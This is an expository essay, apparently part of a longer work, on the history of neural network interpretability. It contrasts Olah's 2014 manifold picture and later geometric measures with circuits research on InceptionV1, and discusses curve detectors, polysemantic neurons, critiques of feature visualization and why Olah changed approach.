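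Studies of rodents fit parts of the pattern. Ansuini and colleagues cite recordings from rats in which later visual areas carry less information about brightness, and they think early network layers have a similar effect. They also cite recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice in which, as in their networks, the variance falls off smoothly over many dimensions with no clear cut-off. These results are consistent with untangling but don't establish that each area makes objects more separable than the one before.

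### What the measures are good for

Like Olah's tables of distances, these measures stay the same if we rotate all the activations in a layer, even though the rotation changes what each neuron responds to. We therefore can't use them to determine whether a particular neuron detects wheels, or whether the network uses wheels to recognize cars.

Naitzat and colleagues write that they did not investigate how a ReLU network carries out the changes in topology, and Chou and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of what the learned features are. Cohen and colleagues came closest to a mechanism by measuring single operations. ReLU usually reduced the radius of the class manifolds but increased their dimension, while max pooling reduced both but usually made the class centres more correlated. Only sequences of operations with trained weights improved the geometry consistently. These measurements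 describe how ReLU tends to change a class manifold, but they don't identify the features a particular network uses to recognise a dog in a photograph.

Researchers mostly use these measures to compare systems, which is easier because the measures ignore individual neurons. No neuron in AlexNet corresponds to a particular neuron in VGG-16 or in a monkey, but researchers can measure the capacity of both networks and the monkey's cortex for the same set of objects. *Neural population geometry* (2021) presents capacity as a way to analyse biological and artificial networks in the same terms. Ansuini and colleagues propose using the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer to estimate how well a network will do on new images without a separate test set.

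Chou and colleagues add a practical argument from neuroscience. Researchers can record the activity of many neurons at once but can't precisely track how the connections between them change, so they need measures that work from activity alone. This limitation doesn't apply to artificial networks, where every weight is available.

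## Evidence from single neurons and the weights between them

We can learn little from a weight until we know what the two neurons it connects respond to. For example, knowing only that neuron 77 in one layer excites neuron 409 in the next doesn't explain how the network recognizes dogs. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore proposed reverse engineering networks in "two not at all easy steps": understand all the neurons correctly, then understand the weights that connect them. This method starts with individual neurons, whereas DiCarlo and Cox had wanted neuroscientists to spend less time on the responses of individual cells.

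Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI worked mostly on InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a convolutional network for classifying ImageNet photographs. Its layers have names such as mixed3b and mixed4c, ordered by depth. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so each "neuron" in this work is a set of copies that respond to the same thing in different places. The label 3b:379 means neuron 379 in mixed3b.

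### How to study a neuron

Feature visualization means optimizing an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights, while feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. Let a(x) be the neuron's activation for image x, added up over all positions. Starting from random noise, we repeatedly change every pixel a little in the direction that raises a(x):

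x ← x + η∇a(x)

Here ∇a(x) lists how fast the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter, and η is the step size. This procedure is called gradient ascent.

On its own, gradient ascent gives an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns, which excite the neuron but don't occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. The optimization therefore needs regularization, which pushes it towards more natural images. Their main method was to transform the image at random before each step, which in effect maximizes the average of a(T(x)) over many small transformations T. A noise pattern usually stops exciting the neuron when it moves by a few pixels, but a curve is still a curve after the same shift. Before each of the 2,560 steps, they shifted the image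 by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also built the image out of waves of different frequencies, scaled so that fine patterns grow more slowly.

Regularizing the optimization with a second network trained on photographs makes the pictures look much more realistic, but it may be unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the second network.

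A researcher who wants to understand a neuron can then proceed as follows:

1. Generate several images that excite the neuron, with a penalty for resembling one another, and guess what they have in common.
2. Look at photographs that excite the neuron strongly, moderately and hardly at all, and revise the guess.
3. Draw artificial images that differ in one property at a time, and measure the response to each.
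4. Read the weights from neurons in the previous layer that are already understood, and check that they would produce this response.
5. Change or delete some weights, and check that the network's behaviour changes as predicted.

Neuron 143 in mixed4a shows why the first two steps are used together. A single optimized image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the top of a dog's head. When several images were optimized with the penalty for resemblance, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so dog fur was a better guess. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, though one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur.

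Photographs alone can also mislead. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 3b:379 show clocks, so an observer might call it a clock detector. Optimizing an image to activate the neuron adds only what raises the activation, and the result is a curve without a clock.

### Ten curve detectors

In mixed3b, ten neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) offers seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) gives most of the detail, often using neuron 3b:379 as an example.

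1. **Feature visualization.** Optimized images always contain curves, even with a penalty for resembling one another.
2. **Photographs.** Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without curves. The groups separated cleanly by activation, with curves at the top.
3. **Synthetic images.** Simple drawings of curves raised the activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Straight lines and sharp corners had much weaker effects.
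4. **Rotation.** As a photograph rotates, one curve detector gradually stops firing and the next one starts.
5. **Construction.** The weights from the previous layer contain a recognizable method for detecting curves.
6. **Use.** Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces.
7. **Reimplementation.** A network with weights set by hand, according to this method, responds to curves in much the same way.

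The fifth argument depends on reading the weights. Leaving out some details of the design, the activation of a curve detector at position p is

h(p) = max(0, b + Σᵢ Σ_δ wᵢ(δ)aᵢ(p + δ))

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the previous layer, and δ runs over a 5 × 5 grid of nearby positions. Each pair of neurons therefore has 25 weights, which we can draw as a small picture. Mixed3a, the layer before, already contains simpler curve detectors. For a simpler detector with a similar orientation, the positive weights themselves form a curve. At each point along its preferred curve, the later neuron adds up evidence for a short piece of curve that runs in the right direction. For a simpler detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. When the later neuron's preferred orientation changes, the pattern of weights rotates with it.

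Olah tested this understanding by writing a small program to set the weights of a new network, which had hundreds of neurons over five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Nielsen could set weights by hand for bumps on a line because he knew what each unit was for, and Olah did the same for part of a trained image network. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the new network's neurons approximate those in InceptionV1 on drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations, but they handle varied colours and textures less well. The method is enough to produce most of the measured behaviour, though InceptionV1 also has many smaller weights that nobody has explained.

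The evidence from photographs is weaker than the drawings suggest. Neuron 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images that Cammarata labelled as curves excite it barely or not at all. When responses are weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total. Cammarata and colleagues attribute much of the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. When they traced which earlier neurons had caused the response, they often found faint curves that the labeller had missed. Barely visible changes to a drawing can also move the neurons' activation by several standard deviations.

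Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a set of striking pictures. The seven arguments could have contradicted each other, and the last three concern the weights, not only the neuron's responses. The same method works on features that nobody expected. *Zoom In* describes neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a contrast that often occurs at the edge of an object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows that they also respond to this contrast where there is no edge, so it would be wrong to call them edge detectors.

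### Dogs facing left and right

InceptionV1 has to recognize a dog whether it faces left or right. In the manifold picture, images of a dog's head turning form a curve, and the layers flatten it. Olah and colleagues traced how one group of neurons handles the two orientations.

The circuit runs through four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c, and has two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. At each step, a neuron in one pathway excites the next neuron in its own pathway and inhibits the corresponding neuron in the other. The weights also depend on position. A detector for a left-facing head with a neck responds to the head only on the left, where a left-facing animal's head would be. Later neurons then combine the two pathways and respond to heads facing either way. Their positive weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each pathway,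 which lets the snouts meet at the same point.

A simplified version of the circuit shows what the inhibition does. Let L and R be the activations of a left-facing and a right-facing head detector. If each inhibits the other's successor with equal strength, and a later neuron adds the results, its activation is

max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L) = |L − R|

This is the same folding operation that Keup and Ren and Lim studied, but here one end of the folded line stands for "facing left" and the other for "facing right". The table uses made-up activations and includes a cruder design that just adds L and R.

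| Image | L | R | After inhibition | Combined | Crude sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 and 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Head facing right | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Jumble with parts of both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

In this example, the network first makes the two head orientations less alike, increasing the angle between them in activation space from 46 to 90 degrees, and the last neuron then merges them. "Flattening" describes this process poorly, although measurements might well show a flatter or smaller class manifold at the end.

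Both designs in the table give the same answer for left-facing and right-facing heads, so we can't tell which one a network uses from the fact that it ignores orientation. They differ on the jumble, which the crude sum scores very highly as a dog. Olah and colleagues had thought that the network could easily have learned something like the crude design, detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, and they were surprised that training had produced the more elaborate one. The real circuit is messier than the formula. They claim only that it partly resembles "one or the other, but not both", and they note that some parts of the head also influence the later detectors without going through the two pathways.

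The circuit account also predicts the effect of removing a neuron. In the simplified version, deleting the neuron that computes max(0, R − L) leaves the response to left-facing heads at 0.6 but reduces the response to right-facing heads to zero. *Zoom In* left such tests of the dog circuit for later. In his talk, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks causes the network to misclassify animals facing right. A full test would also have to show that left-facing animals are unaffected. Still, the prediction is more specific than anything that follows from the claim that layers flatten variation in pose.

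### Neurons with several meanings

Reading weights is much harder when a neuron responds to unrelated things. The usual example of such a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimized to activate the neuron show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which is evidence against the neuron responding to some subtle property they have in common, such as a shiny, rounded shape.

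Suppose one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings. There are 25 ways to pair their meanings, but all of them share the same weights. A positive weight might exist because wheels are evidence for cars, but it would also let the first neuron's other four meanings excite the second neuron. Nobody can interpret one of these pairings without considering the rest. *Zoom In* calls polysemantic neurons a major challenge that significantly limits what researchers can work out about a network.

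Olah and colleagues reply that at least some of this mixing has a purpose. In layer mixed4c they found a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, and has no equally pure car detector. They named this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so a later layer can usually separate a shared neuron's responses to cars from its responses to dogs.

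A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, though with some interference between them.

This explains why polysemantic neurons might exist, but it doesn't make them easier to interpret, and it means the neuron may be the wrong unit to study. *Zoom In* already defines features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, with single neurons as a common special case. But the earlier *Feature Visualization* reports having "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions. It also reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than neurons. This supports starting with neurons, but it also makes it hard to know whether the network uses a given interpretable direction.

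### Can the visualizations be trusted?

Images that excite a neuron strongly may be a poor guide to how it responds to ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show anything. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images and routes them differently. A neuron could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated every neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

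Their test on the ordinary InceptionV1 matters more here, because nobody had tampered with the network that Olah studied. Each neuron in the last layer stands for a known class. For each class, they compared the activations that the neuron's visualization caused in earlier layers with those that photographs of the class caused. They scored the similarity on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs from the same class, and 0 means only as similar as photographs from different classes. The visualizations scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. A visualization can therefore excite the cat neuron by a largely different route through the network than a photograph of a cat does.

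Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what anyone can learn from such images. Two neurons can reach their highest and lowest activations on the same images and still respond differently to other images. Without knowing more about a neuron, nobody can guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image will bring it closer to its maximum or its minimum. This holds even if we know that the neuron's response never falls as any pixel gets brighter.

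Experiments with people support the same conclusion. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants chose which of two images would excite a neuron more. They were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% of the time after seeing photographs that excite the neuron, compared with 50% for guessing. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested whether people could predict which of two covered patches would change a neuron's activation more. They were right about two thirds of the time with the alternatives to synthetic images, and synthetic images did not help substantially more. This is evidence against a main argument for feature visualization, that it separates what causes a neuron to fire from what only correlates with its firing.

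None of these results refutes the case for curve detectors, because feature visualization is only one of the seven arguments for them. *Feature Visualization* conceded that the technique would never be enough alone. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining it with other methods. They also tested only the last layer of InceptionV1, whereas 3b:379 is close enough to the input that researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels.

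The objection is stronger for deeper neurons. Weights are independent evidence only if we already know what the neurons in the previous layer detect, and for dog heads that knowledge comes largely from visualizations and photographs. If those labels are wrong, the explanation of the circuit may be wrong too. Editing the network is a better check. If editing the right-facing detector made the network misclassify right-facing animals, that would be hard to explain if the neuron detected something else.

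### Picked examples

The findings about curves and dog heads may not hold for the rest of the network. Curve detectors are easy to test because artificial curves are simple to draw and the neurons are only a few layers deep, which is partly why Cammarata and colleagues chose them. They expected to spend a week on this family of ten neurons but spent months, and InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons.

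In his talk, Olah answered that his team understood about 3,000 of these neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. This is far more than a handful of favourites, but it excludes about 70% of the network, and the team itself judged which neurons it understood. Such judgements can be hard to make. For example, neuron 4a:406 looks like a curve detector with odd secondary responses until one sees the photographs that excite it, which show the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle.

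The weights of the ten curve detectors are rotated versions of one another, so a researcher who understands one already understands much about the others. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other image networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, which suggests that researchers won't have to start again with every new model. But they called this evidence anecdotal, and it covers only simple features in early layers.

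### Features and circuits in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work looks for directions instead of neurons, using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. The ten curve neurons had left gaps at some orientations, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found directions that fill them, along with directions that split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) added examples of superposition across layers, but concluded that understanding the network on a larger scale needs more work. However, *DUNE* (2026), a paper on disentangling polysemantic neurons, cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which makes it harder to regard any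 one set as the network's true components. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) cites reports that simple baselines can outperform sparse autoencoders, and that the autoencoders can find interpretable features even in networks with random weights, which would mean that an interpretable feature isn't necessarily something the network has learned.

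## Why the picture was dropped: the record, Olah's account and the missing procedure

Olah's publications between 2014 and 2020 show no clean break with the manifold picture. He began to study what networks detect in images while he was still developing it, and he was using projections again as late as 2019. His explanations for dropping it came later and are brief. They are consistent with a weakness in the picture, which never led to a procedure for explaining a particular network.

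### Two overlapping lines of work

When Olah posted *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* in April 2014, he called it a developing research project and invited feedback. He followed it with essays on projections in October 2014 and January 2015. In the second, *Visualizing Representations*, he predicted that dimensionality reduction could give researchers "a lot of traction on understanding neural networks".

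At that time Olah was moving towards larger objects of study. He wrote that looking at a representation, instead of at what a network does to one input, is a step up the "ladder of abstraction", because a representation covers the whole space of inputs. His meta-SNE map was a second step, since each point on it stands for an entire network.

Five months later, in June 2015, Google published *Inceptionism*, a blog post by Alexander Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka. They altered images step by step to increase the activation of a class or layer in an image network, a technique that became famous as DeepDream. The images for the class "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with arms attached, which suggested that the network hadn't learned to distinguish the weight from the person lifting it. Olah later presented his work on neurons as a continuation of this project. In a 2018 blog post, *The Building Blocks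 of Interpretability*, he and Arvind Satyanarayan wrote that the same techniques could show what individual neurons do.

In September 2015 Olah returned to representations in another essay, *Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming*. He described three competing narratives about deep learning. One draws analogies with biology, one is about representations, meaning transformations of data and the manifold hypothesis, and one treats networks as finding hidden variables in a probabilistic model. Olah thought more than one of them could be right, and he chose to extend the one about representations.

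Olah proposed that a representation in a network is like a type in a programming language. A type specifies how a program encodes some kind of data, such as a date, in bits. One function can use another's output only if the types match, and a layer can likewise use another layer's output only if it has learned to work with that representation. He also compared network designs to standard operations in functional programming. For example, a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time resembles a "fold", which combines a list into a single result by applying the same function repeatedly. The essay gives no sign that he was about to concentrate on neurons.

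*Feature Visualization* followed in 2017. *Activation Atlas* (2019), by Shan Carter, Olah and colleagues, returned to projections. They collected activations from a million images, laid them out on a plane and used feature visualization to draw a picture for each region. *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020. Olah, who in 2015 had compared whole networks with each other, was now studying the individual weights of one network.

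There is no known record that Olah's five co-authors on *Zoom In* ever held the manifold view. His 2014 essay thanks six people for their comments, but none of the five. Carter, one of the five co-authors, helped build TensorFlow Playground, which Olah's drawings inspired. He and Ludwig Schubert, another co-author, also worked on *Activation Atlas*, which uses a projection to let people browse activations. But people can use a projection this way without believing that layers untangle class manifolds. The evidence about why anyone dropped the picture therefore concerns only Olah. Other researchers went on to count Betti numbers and measure capacity.

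### Olah's explanations

He explained more fully in an interview released in August 2021, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that many of the approaches he had tried had failed, often for reasons that were obvious in retrospect. The topological approach, he said, "doesn't scale to anything beyond the most trivial systems". He then tried dimensionality reduction, which didn't work very well either, "at least for me". He settled on working out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect, an approach he called "almost stupidly simple".

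In May 2025 Olah joined an online discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an essay that builds on his own from 2014. He wrote that he had "tried really hard to use topology as a way to understand neural networks", citing the two essays on projections as examples. He said the topological perspective had been useful in places, but after a decade he hadn't "gotten that much traction out of it". He'd had much more success with circuits and with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in a network's activation space.

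Another participant objected that some networks seem to model manifolds explicitly. Olah replied that linear representations "aren't necessarily in tension with the manifold hypothesis". So he was complaining that the topological approach had produced little, not claiming that the picture was false.

Olah's 2025 comment is weak evidence of his motives. He wrote it about ten years after the events, in a few sentences, when he was already well known for circuits. It shows which approach worked better for him, but he may have changed direction in 2015 for some other reason and only later found the new approach more productive. The interview is better evidence, though the speakers recorded at least part of it about a year after *Zoom In* appeared, since they mention a paper from March 2021 as a couple of weeks old.

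His remark about scale also needs qualification. It's true of the drawings, which require layers of two or three neurons, and mostly true of the theorems. But by 2020 Cohen and colleagues had measured the capacity of networks as large as ResNet-50, so at least some of the geometry did scale.

The circuits approach also had a scaling problem and could not explain a whole large network. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, millions of times more. He called this the main downside of the approach.

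The more important difference is what researchers can do when they can't explain the whole network. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah suggested understanding small portions rigorously and then gradually growing them. Researchers would need portions they can understand separately, which are hard to find in the manifold picture.

### No part to study next

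Suppose we have an accurate image network and want to know how it recognizes dogs. According to the manifold picture, the layers transform the images until a hyperplane separates the dogs from everything else. We can also measure how much each layer contributes, and might find that capacity rises sharply at the twelfth layer. But that layer may have hundreds of thousands of weights, and the measurement doesn't show which ones to examine. The picture does have parts smaller than a class manifold, such as clusters of similar dogs, but these are sets of inputs rather than parts of the network.

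Circuits research takes a lot of work, but at every stage it is clear what to check next. In the 2023 talk, Olah compared a trained network to a compiled program whose source code doesn't exist. In his comparison, the neurons, or combinations of them, are the variables and the weights are the instructions. To understand a car detector, researchers read the weights connecting it to the detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies in the previous layer. If they doubt that the window detector detects windows, they can read its weights too, and continue back to the pixels.

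Projections sometimes lead to discoveries, as when Rauber and colleagues noticed that each house number formed two clusters, but only when the plot contains something unexpected. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah compared a network to a telescope. Viewers see the stars and notice the lens only if it has a scratch. He thought we learn about networks from their representations mostly through unexpected behaviour or comparisons. We learn little from a plot that looks as we expected, and it leaves us with no obvious next step.

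Researchers who study class manifolds also have to choose the classes in advance, because they need labels to colour a projection or measure capacity. This is easy for handwritten digits but harder for a model like CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions and which has no fixed list of classes. By studying its neurons, Olah and his colleagues found that about 5% of its last layer deals with geography, such as particular countries. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he would never have guessed this. Someone comparing class manifolds could have found it only if they had thought to sort the images by region. Neurons come as a ready-made list, so researchers can go through them and find categories that nobody had in mind.

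Researchers can also build on each other's results, because everyone who studies InceptionV1 can look at the same neurons. When one researcher writes about neuron 3b:379, another can look it up on Microscope, a website OpenAI created that shows each neuron. A cluster in a t-SNE plot has no permanent name and may look different the next time someone runs the algorithm.

Explaining one layer also helps explain the next. Once researchers understood the curve detectors, they could use them to explain the detectors for circles and spirals. Olah estimated that the symmetry among the curve detectors made their circuits about 50 times simpler to understand. Knowing the fifth layer's capacity doesn't similarly help researchers interpret the sixth.

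Geometric findings add up to general knowledge about networks. For example, Ansuini and colleagues measured a rise and fall in intrinsic dimension that holds for image classifiers in general. But such findings can't be combined to explain how a particular classifier recognizes a dog.

### When a rotation matters

Meta-SNE ignores swapped neurons and rotated representations, which Olah called "unimportant differences" in *Visualizing Representations*. Swapping neurons is unimportant as long as their weights move with them, but whether a rotation is important depends on where in the layer it happens.

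Suppose first that we rotate the finished representation h, after the nonlinearity. If R is the rotation and V is the next layer's weight matrix, the next layer can cancel the rotation by using VR⁻¹ in place of V:

VR⁻¹(Rh) = Vh

Two networks that differ only in this way give the same answers, so it was reasonable for Olah to treat them as equivalent.

But if we apply a rotation R to the weighted sums z = Wx + b before the layer applies its nonlinearity f, the result f(Rz) is generally not a rotated version of f(z), because f acts on each coordinate separately. The table shows what happens to the points (1, −1) and (−1, −1) when f is ReLU, with arrows marking ReLU's effect.

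| Rotation before ReLU | First point | Second point | Distance after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) → (1, 0) | (−1, −1) → (0, 0) | 1 |
| 45° counter-clockwise | (1.41, 0) → (1.41, 0) | (0, −1.41) → (0, 0) | 1.41 |
| 45° clockwise | (0, −1.41) → (0, 0) | (−1.41, 0) → (0, 0) | 0 |

Before ReLU, the two points are 2 apart in every row. Afterwards they may be 1.41 apart, 1 apart, or in the same place. The clockwise rotation merges them, so if they belong to different classes, no later layer can separate them. The distances before ReLU are the same in all three cases, so they can't help us predict which result we would get.

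This objection doesn't apply to Olah's drawings from 2014. Their layers have two neurons each, so the axes are visible, and his animation squashes the plane along them. Methods for wide layers, such as meta-SNE, CKA and capacity, lose the axes, and wide layers most need explaining. *Visualizing Representations* even contains evidence that the axes matter, since the cube corners and spouts Olah noticed there line up with the neurons.

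In the 2023 talk, Olah linked the many neurons with recognizable meanings to the activation function, which gives the layer a "privileged basis", meaning that the layer treats some axes differently from all other directions. Many features don't line up with neurons, as polysemantic neurons show, so the right directions may not be the axes. But a feature is still a particular direction, and researchers can follow the weights into and out of it, though they can't recover any particular direction from a table of distances.

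### Changing one weight

A good explanation of a network should help us predict what happens when we change it. Suppose we increase the weight from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer by a small amount δ. For an input that gives neuron j the activation xⱼ, the weighted sum at neuron i changes by

δxⱼ

and the sums at all the other neurons stay the same. In geometric terms, every point slides parallel to axis i, and the points with the largest xⱼ slide furthest. This description is exact. In a network with two neurons per layer, we could draw the result and see which points cross the boundary.

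In a wide network, we would need to know which inputs make neuron j fire strongly, since those are the ones that move, and what the later layers do with neuron i. If neuron j detects wheels and neuron i detects cars, a larger weight from j to i should make the network more likely to classify photographs with wheels as cars. Predicting this requires finding out what the two neurons respond to, which is what circuits researchers do.

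We can use the theorems to predict some effects of changing a network. If we remove any one of the three hidden units from a network that separates the disc from the ring, the network can no longer be perfectly accurate. But we can't tell from the theorem which points it will misclassify.

The difference between the approaches is clearest when researchers set weights by hand. At the end of *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, Olah wrote that it would be hard for standard layers to represent the right manipulations of manifolds compactly, even with cleverly chosen weights. He later set the weights of a whole network of curve detectors. He could do this because his explanation specified which earlier neurons should excite each neuron and at which positions, whereas the instruction to separate one class manifold from another doesn't specify any weights.

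In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said that researchers can gain much more confidence in a result by turning it into a concrete prediction about a system's behaviour. He and his colleagues had found that some neurons in CLIP respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. If the model relies on such neurons, writing the name of one object on another should confuse it. When someone put a note with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP did identify the apple as an iPod.

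### What the picture did suggest

The manifold picture did produce suggestions, but they were mostly about how to build networks. Olah wrote in 2014 that the more he thought about standard layers, the more "disenchanted" he felt, because he found it hard to believe they were good at manipulating manifolds. He proposed two replacements.

In the first, the layer learns the direction in which to push each region of space. It stores a few anchor points, perhaps taken from the training data, and learns an arrow for each. With two anchors, a point x moves by

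F(x) = (v₀f₀(x) + v₁f₁(x)) / (1 + f₀(x) + f₁(x))

where v₀ and v₁ are the arrows, and f₀ and f₁ are bell-shaped bumps around the anchors. If the bumps have a height of 1, a point at the first anchor and far from the second moves by half of v₀, while a point far from both hardly moves. The layer can therefore rearrange one region without disturbing the rest. Olah reported no experiments with this design. Residual networks, which appeared the following year, also add a learned displacement to each point, but they compute it with ordinary layers.

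His second proposal was to classify an input by its nearest neighbours. He suspected that linear separability was too much to demand, and thought this would be more natural because points of one class only need to be closer to each other than to points of other classes. He first tried it on networks that already classified MNIST with an error rate of 1%. He removed the softmax layer and used nearby training images to determine the class, which consistently lowered the error rate by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. On the standard test set of 10,000 images, that is 10 to 20 fewer mistakes out of about 100.

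He then trained networks for this kind of classification from the start. Comparing every image with the full training set would have been too slow, so he classified each image in a small batch by the others in the batch, giving closer ones more weight. If d(x, xᵢ) is the distance between the representations of images x and xᵢ, the score for a class c is

Σ (1/d(x, xᵢ) for images i in class c) / Σ (1/d(x, xᵢ) for all other images in the batch)

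The score changes smoothly with the representation, so gradient descent can improve it. But even with a sophisticated design, the error rate was 4% to 5%, at least four times that of the ordinary networks. Olah put very little effort into tuning the training, so the result doesn't show that the idea was bad.

Dupont and colleagues later had more success with a design based on topology, which gave neural ODEs extra dimensions. In all these cases, the researchers could judge a design by its accuracy without explaining what an existing network was doing.

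One of Olah's suggestions comes closer to a method of explanation. He expected a network's output to change steeply where the network stretches tangled classes thin instead of separating them. He thought adversarial examples showed this happening, and recommended penalizing steep derivatives during training. Researchers could also search a trained network for steep places, for instance with the matrix of derivatives that Hauser and Ray used. They could repeat the search on any network whose derivatives they can compute, and check each result by changing an image slightly and seeing whether the classification changes.

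This is a real diagnostic procedure, and it counts against any claim that the geometric view gave researchers nothing to try on a trained network. But it only finds the inputs where the network is sensitive and doesn't identify which features cause the sensitivity. That sensitivity may also have nothing to do with tangled classes.

Topology can also be used to study weights. *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper, treats each small grid of weights in a convolutional layer as a point and studies the shape the points form. For example, filters for edges at every angle would form a circle. The paper finds simple global structures in layers at depths from 1 to 13 and shows how they change during training. So repeatable topological procedures exist for studying a network's parameters, but this one has little to do with untangling because its points are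 filters, not inputs. It can reveal that a layer has edge filters at every angle, but we would still have to trace the connections to learn how the network uses them.

### Tools, colleagues and taste

Olah might have changed direction even if the manifold picture had led to a good procedure, partly because better tools appeared at the right time. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers often looked at the weights in a network's first layer, which connect directly to the colours of the pixels, but almost never at deeper weights, probably because they didn't know what the neurons at either end responded to. In 2014, it would have been hard to study those deeper weights.

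The tools improved quickly from 2015. In the same month as *Inceptionism*, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced regularization methods that made optimized images clearer, along with free software that worked on existing networks with little setup. Better tools probably explain a good deal about why Olah turned to neurons when he did, but less about why he didn't go back to topology, since researchers also gained better geometric tools, including persistent homology and measures like CKA.

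Olah's colleagues also mattered. He wrote the essays of 2014 and 2015 alone, with comments from many people, while *Feature Visualization* has three authors and *Zoom In* has six. The later work needed a group because it involved examining thousands of neurons and sorting hundreds of photographs by hand, whereas one person can animate a spiral. When Olah described the change in 2021, he credited his collaborators with much of the work but didn't say that any of them had persuaded him to give up topology.

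Taste is harder to assess as an explanation. In a second interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah said that he often looks for ideas that other researchers undervalue, and described understanding networks in detail as a big bet that most people weren't making. Hauser and Ray still called the geometric view a minority perspective in 2017, so the manifold picture probably hadn't become too popular to interest him, even though LeCun and colleagues had put one of his drawings in *Nature* in 2015.

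He was also suspicious of summary statistics. He mentioned Anscombe's quartet, a group of data sets that have the same averages and spreads but look very different when plotted. This suspicion might have put him off measures such as capacity, which reduce a layer to one number, but it can't explain why he gave up his own drawings, in which he tried to show as much detail as possible. The geometric approach also appealed to him. In *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* he wrote that he still liked nearest-neighbour layers aesthetically, even after they had produced several times as many errors. If he had followed only his taste, he might well have stayed with manifolds for longer.

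Olah's interest in safety probably played some part. In 2016, between the essays on representations and *Feature Visualization*, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people can test a system for the problems they expect, and that he wanted to find the ones nobody had thought of. That goal would make him value a method for examining a network's contents piece by piece, so it is hard to separate his interest in safety from the lack of a procedure as reasons for dropping the picture. That lack would have mattered less to a researcher who wanted only to build more accurate classifiers.

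In the same interview, Olah borrowed the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea that rival schools in a young field differ less in their theories than in the phenomena they pay attention to. Early students of electricity, for example, disagreed about whether to focus on how charges repel each other or on how current flows. Olah said that circuits researchers focus on features and the connections between them. On this account, he could drop the manifold picture without an experiment that refuted it, and he has never cited such an experiment.

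## Curved representations found by feature and circuit methods

Since 2024, researchers who study features and circuits have found curved shapes called feature manifolds inside language models. A feature manifold is the curve or surface that a layer's activations trace as a single quantity varies, such as the day of the week or the number of characters in a line of text. It differs from the class manifolds that Olah drew in 2014, each of which is made up of all the inputs of one class.

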